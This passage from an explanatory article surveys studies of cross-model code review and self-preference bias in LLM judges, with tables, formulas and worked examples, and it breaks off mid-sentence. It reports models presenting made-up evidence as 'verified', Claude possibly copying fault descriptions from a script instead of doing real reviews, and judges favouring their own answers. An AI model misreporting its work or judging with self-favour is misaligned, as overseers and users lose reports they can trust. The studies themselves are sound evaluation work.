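Which model did better depended on the kind of work. The table shows F1 for Claude in a new session and for the two stronger outside models.

| Artifact | Claude, no request | GPT-5.4, with request | GPT-5.4, no request | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 37.2% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 38.1% |
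| Scripts for talks | 20.7% | 15.4% | 25.8% | 25.6% |

On tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside reviewer beat all four with Claude, a consistent result, though Song didn't test it for significance. The result for code is weaker evidence that a model reviews its own code best. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in code than Claude did, 40.0% against 36.7%, but scored lower because more of its complaints matched no planted error. If some of those complaints were about real bugs that Claude had introduced by accident, GPT-5.4 lost points under Song's scoring for finding them.

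Withholding the original request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini Flash and 2.2 for Gemini Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that reviewers examine the work more closely when they have no list of requirements to check. But the differences are small, and Song didn't test them. When failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing, all three models gain, by 0.9, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Many planted errors, such as contradictions, are visible without the request, but C's bug was not. These results therefore don't justify hiding the request when checking code.

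### The problems Song discloses

Song audited the records before publishing and reports several problems that make the results less reliable. Claude had transcribed its own 360 baseline reviews into files, and no raw output survives. In one run, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not have come from real reviews. Song dropped that run, along with 14 failed sessions by outside models that the original scoring had treated as reviews with no findings. These changes raised the F1 of Claude's review in the original conversation from 24.5% to 27.1%, which removed most of the apparent advantage of reviewing in a new session.

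The automatic scoring is another weak point. It matched complaints to planted errors by line number and shared keywords, and a matching line number was enough even if the complaint was about something else on that line. Nobody checked the matches by hand. The artifacts and answer key were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so Claude may have lost credit that reviewers writing in Korean received. That would have made the mixed pair look better than it was. GPT-5.4 may also have seen the answer key, because it ran as an agent that could read files and there is no record of which folder it worked in. None of its findings mentions the key, but that doesn't rule out the possibility.

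Song tried the comparison on another researcher's public data from early 2024, in which models had looked for mistakes in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Reviews by two different models caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the same model, but the confidence interval included zero. Those models are very old and the task was different, so the result is weak evidence either way.

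### Two tests on real code

Planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) used real errors. Caridad, who works for Greptile, a company that sells AI code review, collected 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Claude Code had written half of them and OpenAI's Codex the other half. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed every pull request three times.

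Each model caught a larger share of the serious bugs in the other's code than in code from its own company. Recall was 60.0% and 62.0% when the reviewer came from the other company, and 53.7% and 50.5% when it came from the same company, an average gap of about nine points. Running the test in both directions was useful because it helped check whether GPT-5.5 was simply the better reviewer. If it were, it would have had the higher recall on both sets of code, but its recall was higher on Claude's code and lower on Codex's.

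Caridad attributes the gap to models missing the types of bugs they tend to write. For example, Claude's code had more missing behaviour, and GPT-5.5 was better at spotting that. But Caridad's own figures imply that this effect is small. If each reviewer had caught every type of bug at its average rate for that type, GPT-5.5 would have led by about half a point on Claude's code and trailed by about half a point on Codex's. Most of the nine-point gap must come from differences within the types, such as which particular missing behaviour a reviewer notices.

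The test measures only recall, not false alarms, and has no confidence intervals. Caridad judged which bugs were real from developers' reactions, votes and the later history of the code, which leaves out any bug that nobody had noticed. GPT-5.5 at first posted only one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight from Opus, and its recall was very low until Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments. The results on which model is the better reviewer therefore mostly reflect how Caridad worded the prompt. The finding that each model does better on the other's code depends less on the wording, provided the instructions were the same for both sets of code.

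Greptile also has a commercial interest in the result, since it has built a feature that sends code to the model that didn't write it. *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, published by its competitor DeepSource, gives some reason for caution about such tests. It describes an earlier benchmark of 50 pull requests in which Greptile measured its own recall at 82%. When another vendor, Augment Code, ran its own evaluation on the same five projects, Greptile scored 45%.

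In *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) analysed two months of reviews by one software team. Two to four models reviewed each piece of work independently, and a person then decided which findings were real, confirming 154 issues in 18 pieces of work. No model found more than about 64% of the issues in the work it reviewed, and 87 issues (56.5%) were each found by only one model.

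Random misses would give a figure similar to that 56.5%, so it doesn't prove that models from different companies have different blind spots. If two reviewers each catch a random half of the faults, both will catch a quarter of them, only one will catch half, and neither will catch the remaining quarter. Two thirds of the faults they find will therefore have been found by only one of them. To separate random misses from real differences, the team would have needed to run the same model twice on the same code, which it never did.

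Stone also calculates that one provider's models covered 33.6% of the issues on average and two providers' covered 57.1%. These figures exaggerate how much the second provider adds, because they count a provider as missing issues in code it never reviewed. Gemini 3.1 found 6 of the 39 issues in the code it reviewed (15.4%), but the average counts this as 6 of 154 (3.9%). Coverage reaches 100% with all five providers only because the list of issues consists almost entirely of what the models found. Claude, one of the reviewers, also helped draft that list, so Stone does not rank the models beyond noting that Gemini 3.1 was the weakest.

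Stone's data show that a single review of real code misses many bugs, even though each model was told to check and correct its own report before submitting it. Each model's true recall is probably lower than its measured recall, because nobody counted the bugs that every model missed.

### A new session, another try or a stronger reviewer

When a second model finds a bug that the first one missed, the difference between the models is only one possible reason. The second model also started a new conversation and took another look at the code, and it may be a better reviewer.

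Starting a new conversation seems to matter least. In Song's experiment, Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had done the writing, which is not a significant difference. The new session also left out the request, so the comparison doesn't measure that effect alone. Of all the faults Claude found in either kind of session, 59.9% were found in both, while the overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was 46.1%. Asking Claude in the same conversation to look again for anything it had missed lowered its F1 to 21.7%, the only result that differed significantly from Claude's in a new session. None of Caridad's reviewers saw the conversation that had produced the code, but the gap between reviewing their own code and reviewing others' remained.

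Repeating a review can find new faults, even with the same model. In Shopware's *An experiment in working with multiple AI models*, the developer Martin Bens put seven known defects back into an app and had GPT-5.6 models review it. One defect turned up in only one of six identical runs. If a different model had done that run, its different training would have seemed to explain the find. Bens also found differences between models from the same company. Sol and Terra, both versions of GPT-5.6, each found three of the seven defects in a broad review, but not the same three. This was one person's test on one codebase, and Bens ran most of the conditions only once.

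The reviewer's strength is harder to rule out. In July 2026, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same two models Caridad tested, on 116 medium and hard programming problems (*Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, 2026). Each model wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed both sets of programs without running them and returned a final version of each program. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests.

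| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's results by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's by 8.6. The model that wrote better programs was also the more useful reviewer, and a different point of view from another company's model was not enough to improve results. Claude alone did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost, so someone with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

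The harm came from false alarms. Each reviewer repaired three of Claude's ten failing programs, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of the 106 working ones, while Claude broke only three. GPT-5.5 had failed far more of the problems on its own, so it may have changed some of Claude's programs to match its own mistaken idea of the solution, as C tried to do with A's and B's functions. The reviewer could return a program unchanged, but it wasn't first asked whether anything needed changing. Ten failing programs are too few to test Caridad's finding that GPT-5.5 catches more of Claude's bugs than Claude does.

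How well a model finds faults depends on its prompt. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026) compares smaller open models with the leading ones at checking proofs. The smaller models were up to about 10% behind in accuracy and up to about 25% behind in how often they gave the same verdict twice. A set of prompts designed around their typical mistakes brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A weak reviewer may therefore be able to find faults that it misses because its prompt doesn't lead it to check for them.

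A small experiment from August 2026 suggests that having a different model review code can catch more bugs without improving the final code. The blogger clementzach had two cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, write and review solutions to about 400 simple Python problems. The odds of spotting a bug were about a third lower when a model reviewed its own code. But after the reviewers tried to fix what they found, the share of faulty programs was practically the same, because reviews seldom fixed a broken program or broke a working one.

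The results suggest that a reviewer's strength matters more than its difference from the model that wrote the solution. Caridad's test is the best evidence that difference helps in itself, because strength can't explain why each model was the better reviewer of the other's code. Lu and colleagues also found that review tended to work better between less similar models. But in Song's experiment, two reviews by the strongest outside model did nearly as well as reviews by a mixed pair, and in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a weaker outside reviewer was worse than none.

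### Why reviewers reject correct work

C's objection to A's and B's functions is a common type of false alarm. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. One is an invented requirement, such as C's that the second 5 be counted. Another is a crash that the code gives no reason to expect. Models also cite extreme inputs that the task never mentions, wrongly claim that a loop stops one step too early, and reject working code for being slow or hard to read.

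Some of these complaints are easier to dismiss than others. If a reviewer wrongly claims that a program crashes on some input, running it on that input disproves the claim. A complaint about an extreme input is harder to judge, because the programmer may have forgotten to mention that input. For example, many versions of the function that finds the second-largest value would crash on an empty list, and whether that is a bug depends on what the programmer wants to happen.

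A reviewer's knowledge can also be out of date. Song sorted 1,995 false alarms from outside reviewers by keyword, without checking the results by hand, and attributed 187 (9.4%) to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool didn't exist. A reviewer can make this mistake when a tool came out after its training ended. Knowledge gaps accounted for 8% to 9% of GPT-5.4's false alarms, the lowest share, and 10% to 13% of Gemini Flash's, the highest. Access to current documentation would help, and it would also let the reviewer cite a page that the programmer can check.

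Confident wording doesn't help sort real faults from invented ones. Stone reports that Gemini 3.1 most often presented made-up evidence as "verified", including paths to files that didn't exist, and that only checking the source code exposed it. Severity labels help only a little. In Song's data, outside reviewers called 70.0% of the planted errors they found major or critical, but they also used those labels for 54.7% of their false alarms. In Bens's test, Sol marked every finding as urgent.

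### What a critique says about author and reviewer

A fault is evidence against the model that wrote the solution only once someone has confirmed it. If the programmer runs C's function on 5, 5, 3 and gets the wrong answer, 5, that counts against C's code, whichever model suggested the test. Until someone runs the code, A's objection to C's function and C's objection to A's show only that the two models disagree.

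B overlooked a fault when it approved C's function. That counts against B's reviewing, but it doesn't make B's own function any worse. An invented fault is also mainly a reviewing error, but it can reveal a bug in the reviewer's own solution, because the reviewer has solved the same problem. C objected to the missing second 5 because it had misread the request, and the same misreading had caused the bug in its own code. A false alarm is therefore a good reason to recheck the solution of the model that raised it.

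The number of complaints is a poor measure of a solution's quality. Before Caridad changed the instructions, Opus posted about five times as many comments per review as GPT-5.5, so by comment count, an author reviewed by Opus would have looked far worse than an equally good author reviewed by GPT-5.5. Some of Opus's comments were also praise or warnings about possible future problems rather than bug reports.

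Even counts of confirmed faults can mislead if some models' code gets better reviewers than others'. This happens when models of unequal reviewing skill each review every solution but their own. Suppose that A catches 80% of the faults in any code it reviews, B and C each catch 40%, and their misses are unrelated. A and C review B's code and together find 1 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 88%, of its faults. B and C review A's code and find only 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If A's and B's code contain equally many faults, A's will seem to have about a quarter fewer because the best reviewer never reviews its own work. An outside reviewer that checks all the code would narrow the gap, and running the same test on every solution would remove it for the faults that the test can catch.

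## Favouring one's own solution

Self-preference means that a reviewer rates its own solution higher than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a model that wrote the best answer is right to prefer it. In the round with A, B and C, A's function was better than C's, so if both models had preferred their own, only C would have been wrong.

Suppose models A and C each compare their own code with B's on 100 requests, and exactly one of the two programs works each time. A's program works 80 times. A picks it in 78 of those cases and in 4 of the 20 where only B's works. C's program works 40 times. C picks it in 38 of those cases and in 30 of the other 60. C is the more biased reviewer, because it picks its own program in 50% of the cases where that program is broken, compared with 20% for A. A picks its own program more often overall (82% of the time, compared with 68% for C) because its program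 works more often.

A fairer measure subtracts the share of comparisons that each model deserved to win. This gives 82 − 80 = 2 points for A and 68 − 40 = 28 points for C. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference into the credit a model wrongly gives itself and the credit it wrongly withholds:

bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − g).

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the model's own solution is better, h is how often it picks its own solution when that solution is worse, and g is how often it picks its own solution when that solution is better. For C, the bias is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.28. The two kinds of error can cancel out. If A had rejected four of its working programs instead of two, its bias would have been zero, even though it would still have chosen four of its broken programs over working ones.

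### Checking the verdicts against an answer key

With an answer key, researchers can look at h directly. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 maths problems, 1,000 general-knowledge questions and a set of Python tasks with tests. Eleven models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven rivals, ranging from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Every reviewer had the same rivals and saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names.

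The researchers call it harmful self-preference when a reviewer chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. The rate is

own wrong answers chosen over right ones / all pairs in which only the rival was right.

This is 4/20 (20%) for A and 30/60 (50%) for C. Legitimate self-preference is the share of a model's choices of its own solution that were correct, counting only pairs in which exactly one solution was right. It is 78/82 (95%) for A and 38/68 (56%) for C.

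Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answer in 55.2% of all maths comparisons. When exactly one answer was right and it picked its own, it was correct 97.3% of the time. But when only the rival's answer was right, it picked its own 86.2% of the time. The other models followed the same pattern on maths and general knowledge. Those that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, usually correctly, but were also more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong.

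The 86.2% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each rival, and five of those rates are 100%. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from very few cases. Against GPT-4o, the strongest rival, Qwen's rate was 53.3%.

### Independent judges and human ratings

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers need some other estimate of what each answer deserves. A different team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call the gold judgment. Their measure is the share of comparisons a reviewer awards to its own answers, minus the share the gold judges award to the same answers. In theory this equals the average of

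σ(δ + b) − σ(δ),

where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the bonus the reviewer gives itself, and σ again turns a number into a probability.

When Qwen 2.5 72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it awarded itself 52.3% of the wins. The gold judges gave it 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, which on its own could suggest that Qwen was biased. The gold judges are also fallible, and agreed with the human choice on 74 of the 100 pairs that people also judged.

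The formula also shows that the score depends on how evenly matched the two models are. When b = 0.5 and the two models' answers are equally good, the reviewer picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, a gap of 12 points. When the reviewer's answers are much better (δ = 3), the same bonus raises the rate only from 95% to 97%. A low score can therefore mean that the reviewer is fair or that one model is much better than the other.

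*Beyond the Surface* reports that bias shrinks with size, from 41.7 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B to 2.1 points for the 14B version, both against Llama 3.1 70B. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models have more harmful self-preference, because the gold-judgment score covers all comparisons, while the harmful rate covers only those in which the reviewer's own answer is worse. For example, a weak model whose answer is worse in 80% of comparisons, and which picks itself in half of those, gains 40 points of undeserved credit. A strong model whose answer is worse in only 10% gains 8.6 points, even if it picks itself in 86% of them.

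Neither method allows for reviewers that are simply more generous or stricter with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with this by fitting a regression to the scores. In simplified form, it is

reviewer's score = generosity + β × human score + γ if the solution is its own + a family term.

β measures how closely the reviewer follows human ratings, and γ is the bonus it gives its own answers. The family term accounts separately for any bonus it gives related models. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and generosity is zero, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the reviewer did.

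Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The overrating was slight, but the differences between models were also small. An advantage of about 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

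The regression treats human ratings as the truth. If a model writes in a certain style and scores that style higher than people do, γ will include that preference. Adding answer length to the regression hardly changed the results, so length, at least, doesn't explain them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, adds another control. It measures how much more a judge favours a model than people do, then subtracts the same measure for six control judges. This cancels out any preference that all the AI judges share. Most of the differences were still positive, but only two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, rated their own answers. The rest rated those of related models.

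### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A reviewer that can't solve a problem will often misjudge it, whoever wrote the answers. Roytburg and colleagues argued in January 2026 that earlier studies had counted much of this confusion as self-preference. To check, they took cases in which a reviewer's own answer had lost to a reference answer, then looked for other models whose answers had also lost to that reference. The reviewer compared each losing answer with the reference, and the researchers recorded the probability s that it would vote for the losing one. True self-preference is the average of

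s(own losing answer) − s(another model's losing answer).

If a reviewer picks its own wrong answer 45% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, only five percentage points of the 45% are due to self-preference.

The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, including *Beyond the Surface* and work by Chen and colleagues, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the harmful self-preference disappeared. In half of the experiments, the remainder was not statistically significant. The table shows some of the results.

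| Task | Reviewer | Probability of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Maths | Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Python code | Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Open-ended requests | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Open-ended requests | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |
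| News summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen 2.5 0.5B is the model that scored 41.7 in *Beyond the Surface*. It chose its own answer about half the time when that answer was worse, and it chose other models' worse answers just as often, so it was practically guessing. A reviewer that guesses will pick its own answer about half the time even if that answer is rarely better, and the gold-judgment method counts the extra wins as bias.

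The reduction varied widely between models. On maths, the effect fell to zero or below for seven of the eleven reviewers, but Qwen 2.5 72B kept 31% to 40% of its original effect on maths, general knowledge and code. The largest Qwen models had some of the clearest remaining self-preference, which matters because people tend to choose strong models as reviewers. However, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are about the same size, showed none on maths.

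The method matches answers by whether they lost but ignores how badly they lost. GPT-4's summaries from 2023 or 2024 were compared with losing summaries by Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and a third large model. If the newer models' summaries were better, GPT-4 had good reason to vote for them more often, and its −17.8 would not mean that it underrated itself. Across all the tests, though, the reviewers and the models that replaced them won about equally often, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

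The 89.6% still matters to someone who needs one right answer, because a wrong verdict does the same harm whether it comes from bias or confusion. But if the reviewer doesn't understand the problem, a test case or a stronger reviewer can help, while hiding who wrote each solution can't.

### Models that overrate and underrate themselves

The effect varies in direction as well as size. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point of each other. They showed each model its own answer and an equally good one in both orders, and measured how often it picked its own both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often the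 model picked a designated answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an excess of 22.6 points. At the other end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself only 19.3% of the time, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly overrated themselves, nine underrated themselves, and three showed no clear bias. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.5-Air were poor judges in general, doing little better than chance even when one answer was far better than the other.

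The baseline corrects for reviewers that change their verdict with the order of the answers, but not for a shared style. A model that likes long, bulleted answers and writes them will pick its own, and this doesn't show up in comparisons between other models' answers, because the designated answer is chosen arbitrarily. The quarter-point limit is also tight for such noisy scores, since GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average.

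*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's rating of itself with the ratings other models gave it. On a set of hard user requests, the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o, which rated itself lower than the other models did, to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT-4o had overrated itself compared with human ratings. One possible reason for the different results is that the other models in *UDA* overrated GPT-4o too, which would make a fair rating of itself look too low. The tasks also differed, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found more self-preference for most models on open-ended questions than on summaries.

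*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a medical study, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Counting how often each model put itself first would not have shown this.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated itself and Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated itself, though in different studies with different methods. An organiser therefore can't assume that a new version of a model has the same bias as the old one.

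### Recognition, familiarity and repeated mistakes

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to this idea. The reviewing models judged outputs against a list of criteria and guessed which outputs were their own. The researchers measured harmful self-preference as a ratio comparing a model's treatment of its own outputs with its treatment of others', where 1 means equal treatment. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the reviewer recognised as its own, and lower for its own code that it didn't recognise.

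This is still only a correlation. Liking a text may lead a reviewer to say it wrote the text, rather than the other way round. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the original test on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred other models' losing summaries to their own by 18 to 23 points, though the doubts about how well those summaries matched apply here too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A model could still recognise its own output from the text alone, but the medical study describes the effect as an affinity for that output rather than recognition.

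Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation in 2024: reviewers prefer text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, because a model tends to write words to which it assigns a high probability. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If predictability were the whole cause, a reviewer should favour its own text no more than equally predictable text by others.

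The 2026 study on rubrics tested this by sorting outputs into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable group, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. Predictability therefore doesn't seem to explain self-preference in code, and the health answers in this group showed almost no self-preference. The matching was rough, because a model's own text may still be more predictable than the rest of its group. The other three groups contained too few of the reviewers' own outputs for a reliable comparison.

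The third proposed cause is the reviewer's own mistake. The misreading that made C reject two correct functions would also have led it to approve its own. Roytburg and colleagues' results partly fit this, since reviewers were bad at judging problems they had failed even when their own answer wasn't in the pair. They were also about as uncertain in those comparisons as when judging their own answers.

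The researchers then looked only at other models' answers that contained the same error as the reviewer's. If the error fully explained the favouritism, a reviewer should rate those answers as highly as its own. Eight of the eleven reviewers did not favour their own answers in this test, but three of the larger ones did, by 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. These three therefore favoured something about their own answers besides the error, such as the wording or reasoning.

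The evidence suggests that confusion about hard problems causes most of what older studies called self-preference on tasks with right answers. Familiar style probably adds to it, at least in some models. A model's recognition of its own text is the least certain of the three causes, because nobody has cleanly separated it from a preference for the text.

### Longer reasoning before the verdict

If reviewers favour their own solutions mainly because they don't understand the problem, giving them time to work through it should help. Chen and colleagues had models give verdicts with and without reasoning step by step first. On maths, the reasoning cut harmful self-preference from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 34.3% to 21.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Models trained to reason at length had still lower rates, such as 34.6% for one built on the 32B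 Qwen. But those models also wrote their own answers to the problems, so this comparison changes both the reviewer and the solution it might favour.

Reviewers that judge hard problems better do not necessarily favour their own solutions less. The benefit of reasoning was less clear when Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers. On maths, self-preference was higher with reasoning for two reviewers, rising from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for the 14B version. On general knowledge, self-preference was lower with reasoning for all five reviewers tested. The runs with and without reasoning covered very different numbers of examples, so reasoning alone may not explain these changes.

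There is little evidence that reasoning reduces this bias on open-ended requests. *Beyond the Surface* compares three models built on the same 32B Qwen base. The ordinary version overrated itself by 2.6 points, while two versions trained to reason overrated themselves by 4.8 and 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first sometimes raised the bias slightly. Reasoning can expose an arithmetic error, but when two answers are about equally good, a reviewer may only use it to justify the one it already prefers.

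### Changing the style or splitting the verdict

In *Beyond the Surface*, DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote both answers in the same style before the review. With an "attractive" style, the bias of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, the 7B Qwen assistant's bias fell from 8.4 to 5.9. This is some of the best evidence that style contributes to self-preference, because the experiment changed the style instead of only observing it.

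The result is less certain because the rewriting may have brought the weaker model's answers closer to the stronger one's, which would lower the score even for a reviewer that guesses. The check that the content had stayed the same was also weak, because it compared only the overall meaning of the texts before and after rewriting and could easily miss a changed number.

The same team tried training a Llama and a Qwen model on the same data. These models overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their makers had trained. But few people who run a round can retrain the models, and similar training may give the models similar blind spots.

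Yang and colleagues changed only the prompt. The reviewer chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. The idea is that a familiar style may win on clarity but is less likely to win on all five. In four models with high bias, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, without making the reviewers noticeably worse at spotting clearly better answers. Most of the benefit came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three improved by less than 20% on average and still clearly favoured themselves.

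An organiser can also estimate the bias, γ, and subtract it from the scores a model gives itself, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend. Estimating γ requires human ratings for at least a sample of the answers, preferably from the same kind of task. GPT-4o, for example, gave itself a larger bonus on factual correctness than on most other qualities, so a single correction would be too large for some qualities and too small for others.

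### Why dropping self-scores isn't enough

The simplest remedy is to leave out the scores that models give themselves, as peer scores do. If a model gives itself one extra point, its average rises by a third of a point in a panel of three and by a twelfth in a panel of 12. Dropping self-scores removes that advantage without requiring an estimate of its size.

Barring models from reviewing their own solutions doesn't stop them from judging the others against their own. In the round with A, B and C, no model reviewed itself, but C's two objections still lowered the ratings of A's and B's correct functions to that of C's faulty one.

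A reviewer that marks down solutions unlike its own can come out ahead, even if it never scores itself. Suppose three models, A, B and C, each submit a solution that deserves 8 out of 10. A and B score fairly, but C takes off two points for every solution that differs from its own. If A's and B's solutions both differ from C's, each gets an 8 and a 6, for an average of 7. C gets 8 from both and wins by a full point, because its penalty lowers every average except its own. In a panel of n models, a penalty of p points gives such a reviewer an advantage of p/(n − 1), so a two-point penalty among 12 models gives an advantage of about 0.18 points.

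If C is equally harsh on all its rivals, the organiser can correct for this by subtracting C's average from each of its scores. But suppose a fourth model, D, has misread the request in the same way as C, and C gives D 8 points and A and B only 6. Subtracting C's average leaves D's two-point lead unchanged. The correction suggested by Spiliopoulou and colleagues doesn't remove it either, because γ applies only when a model scores its own work.

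Zhang and colleagues' method is designed to reduce this bias. For each comparison, the reviewer also writes its own answer, and a program measures how similar that answer is to each of the two candidates. A small neural network uses these similarities and the differences between the candidates to adjust the verdict and set its weight. The network learns without human ratings by bringing each reviewer's results closer to the average of all the reviewers.

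On 100 new requests, the average correlation between the reviewers' rankings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The reviewers also agreed with one another much more, but that is weaker evidence, because the training is designed to increase agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their method can strengthen a bias that most of the panel shares. If B and D had misread the request as C did, the correction would pull A's verdicts towards the mistake.

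## Favouring related models and known names

Peer scores exclude the score a model gives itself but include the scores it gives related models. Suppose that in the round with A, B and C, A and B were two versions of the same company's model. B might approve A's code because it resembles code B would write, or because a label names a company with a good reputation. The round's organiser might also work for that company and have picked problems its models are good at.

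People use "vendor bias" to mean family preference, name effects or commercial interest, which have different causes and need different remedies. Family preference is a reviewer's extra support for solutions by related models, usually from the same developer and model line. It can occur even when the reviewer sees only the text of the solution, without names. A name effect is a change in the verdict caused by telling the reviewer who wrote the solution, whether or not the attribution is true. Commercial interest influences how the people running the comparison choose models, tasks and prompts, and which results they publish.

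### Two ways to measure family preference

Awuni and colleagues designed *Who Judges Matters*, which also measured order reversals, mainly to separate family preference from answer quality. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). For each of 194 open-ended requests, a reviewer from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own text, so self-preference can't explain the results.

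The winner of a comparison gets one point, and a tie gives each side half a point. The researchers averaged the verdicts from the two orders. A reviewer's support for a family is the average number of points it gives that family per comparison. Each reviewer's four averages add up to 2, because the six pairs are worth six points in total and each family is in three pairs.

One way to test for bias is to compare a reviewer's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Qwen's reviewer gave Qwen 0.620 and the others a total of 1.380, an average of 0.460. Qwen's lead is therefore 0.160, which makes its reviewer look strongly biased. Yi's reviewer looks fair, since it gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004.

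But Qwen may have written better answers, since reviewers from the other three families gave Qwen an average of 0.544 and Yi only 0.421. A better test of bias is to compare the scores that different reviewers gave the same answers. Qwen's reviewer gave Qwen 0.076 more than the other reviewers did (0.620 against 0.544), and Yi's reviewer also gave Yi 0.076 more (0.497 against 0.421), so the two are equally biased by this measure.

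A little algebra shows why the two tests disagree. Write a reviewer's support for a family as

0.5 + s + e,

where s is the family's strength (how far the average of all four reviewers lies above or below 0.5) and e is the extra support from this particular reviewer. The strengths of the four families add up to zero. The extras also add up to zero, both across the families that one reviewer judges and across the reviewers that judge one family. If Qwen's strength is s, the other three families therefore average −s/3, and the same holds for e. Comparing Qwen with the other families, as judged by Qwen's reviewer, gives

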